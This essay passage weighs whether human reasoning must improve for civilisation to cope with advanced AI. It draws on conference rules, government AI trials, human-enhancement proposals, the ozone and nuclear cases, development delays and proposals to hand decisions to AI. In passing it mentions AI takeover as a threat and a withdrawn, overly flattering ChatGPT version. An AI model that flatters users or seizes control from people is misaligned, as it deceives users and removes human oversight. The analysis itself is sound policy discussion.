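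Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that change will take decades is hard to test soon, but they have also made some nearer-term predictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. This has held so far, since the best bots were level with professional forecasters in Wilson's summer 2026 results, but repeated clear wins for the bots would refute it. One start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If such gains became common, they would be a warning sign for the prediction, though Kalshi's traders aren't a trained team, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

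Narayanan and Kapoor give another test of their view in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a statement they wrote with people who expect much faster change. They accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, developers build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They have also said they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself by automating AI research.

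Both sides in that statement expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, at least, this was wrong by October 2026, when an OpenAI model solved or made progress on hundreds of problems, mostly from a single prompt. But the argument about institutions doesn't depend on that expectation. Direct evidence against that argument would be a series of large organisations that changed important decisions within a year or two of getting better AI advice, without first having to rebuild the way they work.

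### Institutions that changed quickly

Some institutions have changed their rules within months. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. Its organisers then noticed that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions to another conference, ICLR, had risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. After long arguments, STOC's 99-member programme committee voted for experimental rules for 2027.

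Each author can submit at most five papers, under their own name, and STOC requires them to post every paper publicly. They must also record a 20-to-30-minute video in which a human author explains the work. According to STOC's instructions, reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. Authors and reviewers can both use AI if they disclose it.

Despite the limit, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. If three committee members read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read. Authors won't hear the results until February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos help reviewers identify people who don't understand their own papers.

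STOC shows that an institution can recognise a new problem and respond quickly. It had three advantages over the city with the old bridge, and a finance ministry rarely has all of them. The people who saw the problem would have to do the extra reviewing themselves, they could change the rules with one further approval, and they could drop the new rules the following year if they didn't work.

Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced an equally quick change in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. The conference, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in papers for 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take responsibility for it. The conference adopted AI quickly, but that doesn't show that anyone's judgement has improved.

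### Whether using AI means judging better

Governments have adopted AI quickly too. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, a tool built by the British government's AI team, to analyse more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool picked out the main themes in the answers to six questions, officials checked and refined them, and the tool then sorted the responses by theme. The British government compared the results with officials' analysis, reported that the two were nearly identical, and estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year.

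A government should want nearly identical results from a tool meant to save time, but they also mean that ministers learned much the same as they would have without it. The evaluation compared analyses of the responses and didn't test whether the rules on lip fillers turned out better.

Evaluations of AI in ordinary office work leave the same gap. In a late 2024 trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 20,000 British civil servants, users said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own trial from the same period. Staff with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less well. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Copilot has improved since, but the trial shows why officials' estimates of time saved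 are a poor measure of what a department achieves.

Hospitals can adopt AI widely without seeing the effects people expected. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic in the United States uses more than 250 AI models, yet employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. We can't tell from the number of models whether the clinic's doctors make better diagnoses, or even how often they follow the AI's advice.

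An institution can use AI constantly without letting it change any decisions. A minister who has already chosen a policy can have AI write the speech, answer the critics and find supporting studies. The work will be faster and perhaps more persuasive, but the policy will be the same. If the policy is bad, AI may make it harder to stop.

To find out whether AI improves decisions, a government could ask departments to record what they intend to do, then give a random half of them an AI analysis of their options. Researchers would return two years later, as DellaVigna and colleagues did, to see which departments had changed their plans and whether the changes had worked. They would need to count the decisions that AI made worse as well as those it improved, because when new letters did worse than the old ones, the American cities still kept a quarter of them.

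## Whether human reasoning must improve for civilisation to cope with AI

Courses and training games have improved people's reasoning only a little, and institutions often fail to act on good evidence even after paying for it. This is very bad news if civilisation can't cope with AI until people reason better.

### What counts as coping, and whose reasoning matters

In a narrow sense, coping means avoiding irreversible catastrophes, such as human extinction or an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently seize control from people. In a broader sense, it also means governing well, so that people keep a real say over their future. If AI systems made every public decision competently but citizens had no part in those decisions, a country would have coped only in the narrow sense.

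Avoiding catastrophe may depend mostly on the reasoning of a few hundred people in AI companies and governments, who decide which models to train and release. The public influences them through elections, but slowly. Governing well depends much more on the public, because citizens can't keep their say in decisions they don't understand. So even if leaders or AI developers need better judgement, it doesn't follow that everyone does.

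Strictly speaking, better reasoning is necessary only if civilisation is certain to fail without it, which few people believe. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly put the chance of disaster from AI at around 15–25%. On that estimate civilisation will probably cope, but the risk is still too high to accept. A more useful version of the claim is that the risk will stay unacceptably high without better reasoning, whatever else people do. Better reasoning could halve the risk and still not be necessary in this sense, if a good law would also halve it.

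Better reasoning could also be necessary but not enough. If every government understood the danger perfectly but none trusted the others to keep an agreement, they might still fail to act.

### The argument for the necessity claim

The argument has three premises:

1. AI will force people to make decisions whose errors they cannot undo.
2. People's present reasoning is too poor for those decisions.
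3. Nothing else can make up the shortfall.

Many decisions about AI are easy to reverse. xAI changed Grok's instructions back within days, and OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering version of ChatGPT. But a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, and people couldn't switch off an AI system that had already taken control. So some decisions probably fit the first premise, and people may not know in advance which ones.

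They may also have little time. In the October 2025 talk published by Elicit, its chief executive described a common expectation that AI will at some point do much of the research that improves AI. There might then be only 6 to 12 months before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wanted people's ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than their ability to change or destroy it. On this view, coping with AI may require better reasoning than slower technologies did.

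Finnveden gives the clearest support for the premise that present reasoning is too poor. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he writes that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", a tennis term for points lost through a player's own mistake and not the opponent's skill. He reasons that the vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, but many of them underestimate the risk. If he expected them to have well-calibrated beliefs about it, he would more than halve his estimate of the probability of takeover. He says the same of extinction, because he strongly suspects that the people who don't want it could stop the few who do.

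If Finnveden's estimate were 20%, for example, better beliefs would bring it below 10%. That would be a very large gain, but something else might achieve as much. The predicted reduction is also one researcher's judgement, and he could be wrong about how people would act on better beliefs.

Suppose an AI company would gain $50 billion by racing ahead. It believes racing adds 0.1% to the chance of a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, so it races. If the true figure is 2%, the expected cost is $200 billion, and the company would slow down if it knew this. Here the company races only because it has misjudged the risk, so better reasoning would prevent the mistake.

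But suppose the company counts only the harm to itself, which it puts at $1 trillion. The expected cost is then $20 billion, and it races even though it knows the true risk. It may also race because it thinks a rival will build the same system anyway, so slowing down would cost it money without making anyone safer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI leaders in roughly this position. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs seems "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Yet executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow down on their own, and they have no agreement that binds their rivals.

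Reaching such an agreement could itself count as part of good reasoning. Elicit's chief executive includes negotiation, trusted agreements and good governance among the aims of AI for human reasoning. But if "reasoning" covers everything that helps people decide well together, the claim that it must improve becomes true almost by definition. It is more informative to ask whether people need more accurate beliefs and better judgement, and to treat laws and agreements as possible substitutes.

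### Proposals to change people themselves

Some writers think human reasoning falls so far short that people will have to change more than their habits. Yudkowsky first put his hopes in teaching. In *Rationality*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he writes that many causes need supporters who are a little more rational than usual, and that his own organisation's work on AI was an extreme case of this. After years of getting bogged down, he turned to "creating rationalists".

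He later came to favour enhancing human intelligence by biological means. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people who now think they know how to align a superintelligence with alchemists who thought they knew how to make gold. The alchemists could learn from repeated failure, but a failed attempt at superintelligence might kill everyone. The page argues that researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and so find the answer without failing first.

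Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure that human enhancement would work, and they don't want to attempt it while AI companies race. Enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve the problem, so the two would first shut down the development of more powerful AI. If enhancement worked only on embryos, the researchers would also have to grow up first, and a child born in 2030 would not turn 25 until 2055. Even these advocates of enhancement therefore need people to agree to stop AI development before anyone has been enhanced.

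*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) makes a shorter argument for enhancement, using the "reversal test", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped devise. Making people less intelligent would presumably not reduce the risk of extinction. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if people's present intelligence were exactly the best level for avoiding extinction. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

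The argument's weak point is its opening assumption. Less intelligent people might never have built dangerous AI, and more intelligent people might build it sooner. Even if the argument is right and more intelligence would help, civilisation might still cope without it.

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson worry more about what people want. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality suits small groups with simple tools and leaves people badly equipped for technology that affects the whole world and distant generations. They therefore want research into moral enhancement, which might use drugs or genetic changes to make people care more about strangers and the future. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, they point out that only a few states could destroy the world in the mid-twentieth century, but perhaps millions of people will be able to this century.

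Suppose one person in ten million would kill millions of others if he had the means. The chance that at least one such person is among those with the means is about 0.01% if 1,000 people have them, and about 63% if ten million do.

One response would be to improve everyone's morals so much that almost no such people remained. Another would be to keep the means away from most people, for example by building AI models that refuse to help with biological weapons and testing whether users can get around the refusals. The second response is difficult, but it doesn't require changing human nature.

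John Harris, another philosopher, objects in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist largely of improving how people think. Someone who cares deeply about future generations can still support a policy that harms them if she is wrong about its effects. Finnveden makes a similar point about unforced errors, which people with good intentions can commit. Savulescu and Persson, however, fear that cleverer people will speed up science and so make mass killing easier. This is a good reason to specify which abilities need to improve. Better judgement about when to stop would help, but greater skill at building AI might not.

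In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Savulescu and Persson write that moral enhancement by biological means "may be necessary" as one part of an approach that also includes cultural and social measures.

### How the world protected the ozone layer

The world has dealt with at least one global technological danger without any general improvement in human reasoning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to phase out these gases almost completely, and every member of the United Nations joined the protocol. Scientists now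 expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

A small number of scientists reasoned very well, but there is no sign that voters or ministers became better thinkers. Incentives explain much of the ozone treaty's success. In a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an American estimate that the ozone cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could hope to sell their replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a later fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Members could also tighten the cuts as the evidence improved, so they didn't have to get everything right in 1987.

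People were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine. If manufacturers had happened to use bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened all over the world in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

The ozone case counts against the idea that everyone's reasoning must improve before a civilisation can handle a new danger, but it is less reassuring about AI. Instruments measured the ozone layer thinning over years, and manufacturers could switch to a substitute at modest cost. An AI company that agreed to slow down would delay its main product to avoid a harm that may have no measurable warning signs.

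### Nuclear weapons and the evidence of survival

The world has also avoided nuclear war since 1949, when the United States and the Soviet Union first both had atomic bombs. Fear of retaliation gave both sides a strong incentive not to attack. They later added a hotline between their leaders, locks on weapons to prevent unauthorised use, and treaties that limited their arsenals.

Individual judgement also mattered at a few dangerous moments. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was right, as the system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches, but he later said he had not been sure. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, concluded that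 "we lucked out".

So incentives and institutions reduced the danger, and a few people's good judgement or good luck helped at the worst moments. None of this required the public to reason better. But the fact that these arrangements worked doesn't show that they were safe.

If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years from 1949 to 2026 would have been about 93%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 2% it would have been 21%. Avoiding nuclear war was therefore only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, which would have left a 0.03% chance of avoiding one, but weak evidence that the risk was acceptably low.

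A second difficulty applies to catastrophes that would kill everyone. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, however large the risk was, because otherwise nobody would be alive to look. Some philosophers argue that this "anthropic shadow" makes people underestimate such risks, but others reject the argument. In a discussion of Amodei's essay *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one contributor mocks the hope that humanity will survive at the last minute as it has before, and another doubts that the anthropic shadow is real. The arithmetic holds whoever is right, and the dispute matters less for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors.

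Near misses are a better guide to risk than survival is, because people can count them and study what prevented disaster. The number of false alarms in the nuclear age suggests that people were taking larger risks than they realised. This supports the premise that present reasoning is too poor, though it also shows that civilisation can survive for a long time with poor reasoning.

### Better institutions and resilience

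Good institutions can let a small number of experts protect many people who lack their knowledge. Airline passengers don't have to inspect the engines, because regulators require airlines to employ people who do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices could make it very small.

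Such rules would also help with the race between companies, which better beliefs alone may not stop. A company that fears its rivals can be careful without falling behind if the law requires the same of them.

Somebody still has to interpret the tests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that forecasts AI development, supports Amodei's proposals on risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models. But it expects disputed judgement calls about which models to block, because the science of assessing AI risk is so undeveloped. An aircraft inspector knows what a cracked engine part looks like, whereas AI inspectors don't yet have an agreed list of faults. With institutions, therefore, fewer people need excellent judgement, but some still do.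 The institutions also have to be in place in time, and most institutions change slowly.

Resilience means limiting the damage when a decision turns out badly. A hospital that can run on paper for a week will survive a cyberattack that would otherwise close it, and a country that stocks masks and can make vaccines quickly will lose fewer people to an engineered virus. Resilience weakens the premise that AI will force irreversible decisions, because a resilient society can recover from more of its mistakes.

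Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, which would give people time to find and repair weaknesses. People can build resilience without agreeing on exactly what will go wrong, which is a great advantage. But it helps only with damage that a society can survive. If an AI system took control permanently, nobody would be able to repair anything.

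### Slower AI development

If people can't learn to reason faster, AI companies could give them more time by moving more slowly. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. He said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect the model from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

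In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay applies to pretraining, and Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so pretraining can use whatever the researchers have learned by the time it starts. The delay may still be worthwhile, because six weeks of better security can prevent a theft even if the delay hardly changes when powerful AI arrives.

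Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that faking a delay would risk an employee exposing it.

Amodei's other idea, a "waiting period", could slow progress more. A company that had trained a much more capable model couldn't use it to help build future models for a set time. He proposes starting with 60 to 90 days by law, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively. These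 are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Developers can repair a known fault in a model in a few months, but improving how a population reasons takes far longer. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

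Two well-informed groups, both worried about the same danger, therefore disagree about whether to slow down for months or for many years. At least one of them must be badly wrong about what safety requires, and no quick test will show which. Slowing down is a partial substitute for better reasoning, but deciding how much to slow down takes a lot of judgement. Fourteen more years would also help little if researchers learned nothing in that time about how to make AI safe.

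### Letting AI decide

If AI reasons better than people, people could let it make the hard decisions. This idea became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported from unnamed sources that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Supporters argue that if self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, insisting on driving yourself endangers other people for no good reason. On this view, refusing to let a better decision-maker cure diseases or prevent disasters could also be unethical.

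Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February 2026 that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

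Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build.

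Amodei's distinction is sound, but a long series of tasks can add up to governing. An AI that checks whether benefit claims are complete is doing a task. If it also ranks claimants by how much they deserve help, and busy officials approve every ranking, it is setting policy, even though nobody voted to hand over power. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will soon stop understanding finance, politics or science. People could lose their say in this way even if every parliament kept its formal powers.

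The comparison with self-driving cars is also limited. Researchers can count injuries per million miles and compare them with human drivers' record, but they have no such count for constitutions or arms treaties, and people disagree about what a good result would be. The case for letting AI decide is therefore strongest where it is easy to show that AI decides better, while supporters of the necessity claim worry mostly about other decisions.

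A complete handover to AI might prevent a catastrophe if the AI were wise and well aligned, but people would have coped only in the narrow sense.

### Choosing an AI without being an expert

Letting AI decide doesn't remove the need for human judgement, because people have to choose the AI (the regress objection). Suppose a president doubts her judgement about arms control and consults three AI advisers, which disagree. To follow one, she has to judge which is most likely to be right. She could ask a fourth AI to choose, but then she has to decide whether to trust that one.

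It proves less than it seems to. Most people can't judge medicine, yet they choose doctors reasonably well. They check that the doctor has a licence, ask how other patients fared and get a second opinion before a serious operation. The president could likewise look up each adviser's forecasting record, consult evaluators who don't work for its developer, and find out whether the advisers learned from the same sources. She would need some judgement for this, but much less than she would need to settle the arms-control question herself.

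It would also help people to know how good their own judgement is. In a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Caplin, Li and colleagues found that people who judge their own abilities accurately make better use of AI assistance. Someone who is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 90% of the time will tend to overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time. Learning not to overrule a more accurate AI is a more modest goal than learning to reason like an expert.

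The comparison with doctors is also a warning, because for most of history patients chose respected doctors who harmed them. On the day George Washington died in 1799, his physicians drained a large part of his blood, which was accepted practice at the time. A doctor's reputation became a good guide to treatment only after researchers had learned to test which treatments worked. On questions that are slow to check, an AI's reputation may still be as poor a guide to the quality of its advice as a doctor's was in 1799.

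### Whether the substitutes could fail together

People can rely on several substitutes for better reasoning at once. Suppose institutions, resilience, slower development and AI advice each have a 20% chance of failing to prevent a particular disaster. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together only one time in 625. But *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, points out that layers of protection protect less when they depend on one another, so four apparent layers may really be two. Both would fail one time in 25.

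Poor reasoning is a likely reason for safeguards to fail together, because one mistaken belief can defeat several at once. For example, if experts everywhere trusted a faulty safety test and a model passed it, the regulator would approve the model, the company would see no reason to delay it, and emergency planners would prepare for something else. An AI adviser that had learned from the same experts' papers would repeat their conclusion.

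This is the best argument for the necessity claim, because every substitute relies on good reasoning somewhere. But it supports a narrower claim than people usually defend. To avoid a catastrophe, someone has to notice that the test is faulty, and someone with authority has to listen. As with the ozone layer, a few scientists and a few governments with good reasons to act could be enough, even if most people reason no better than before. The public's reasoning matters more if coping includes self-government, since voters who don't understand any of this can't tell whether the people in charge are serving them.

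The narrower need is also much cheaper to meet. Governments could pay several groups to look for errors in the tests that everyone else relies on, choosing groups that use different methods and don't share funders or training data.
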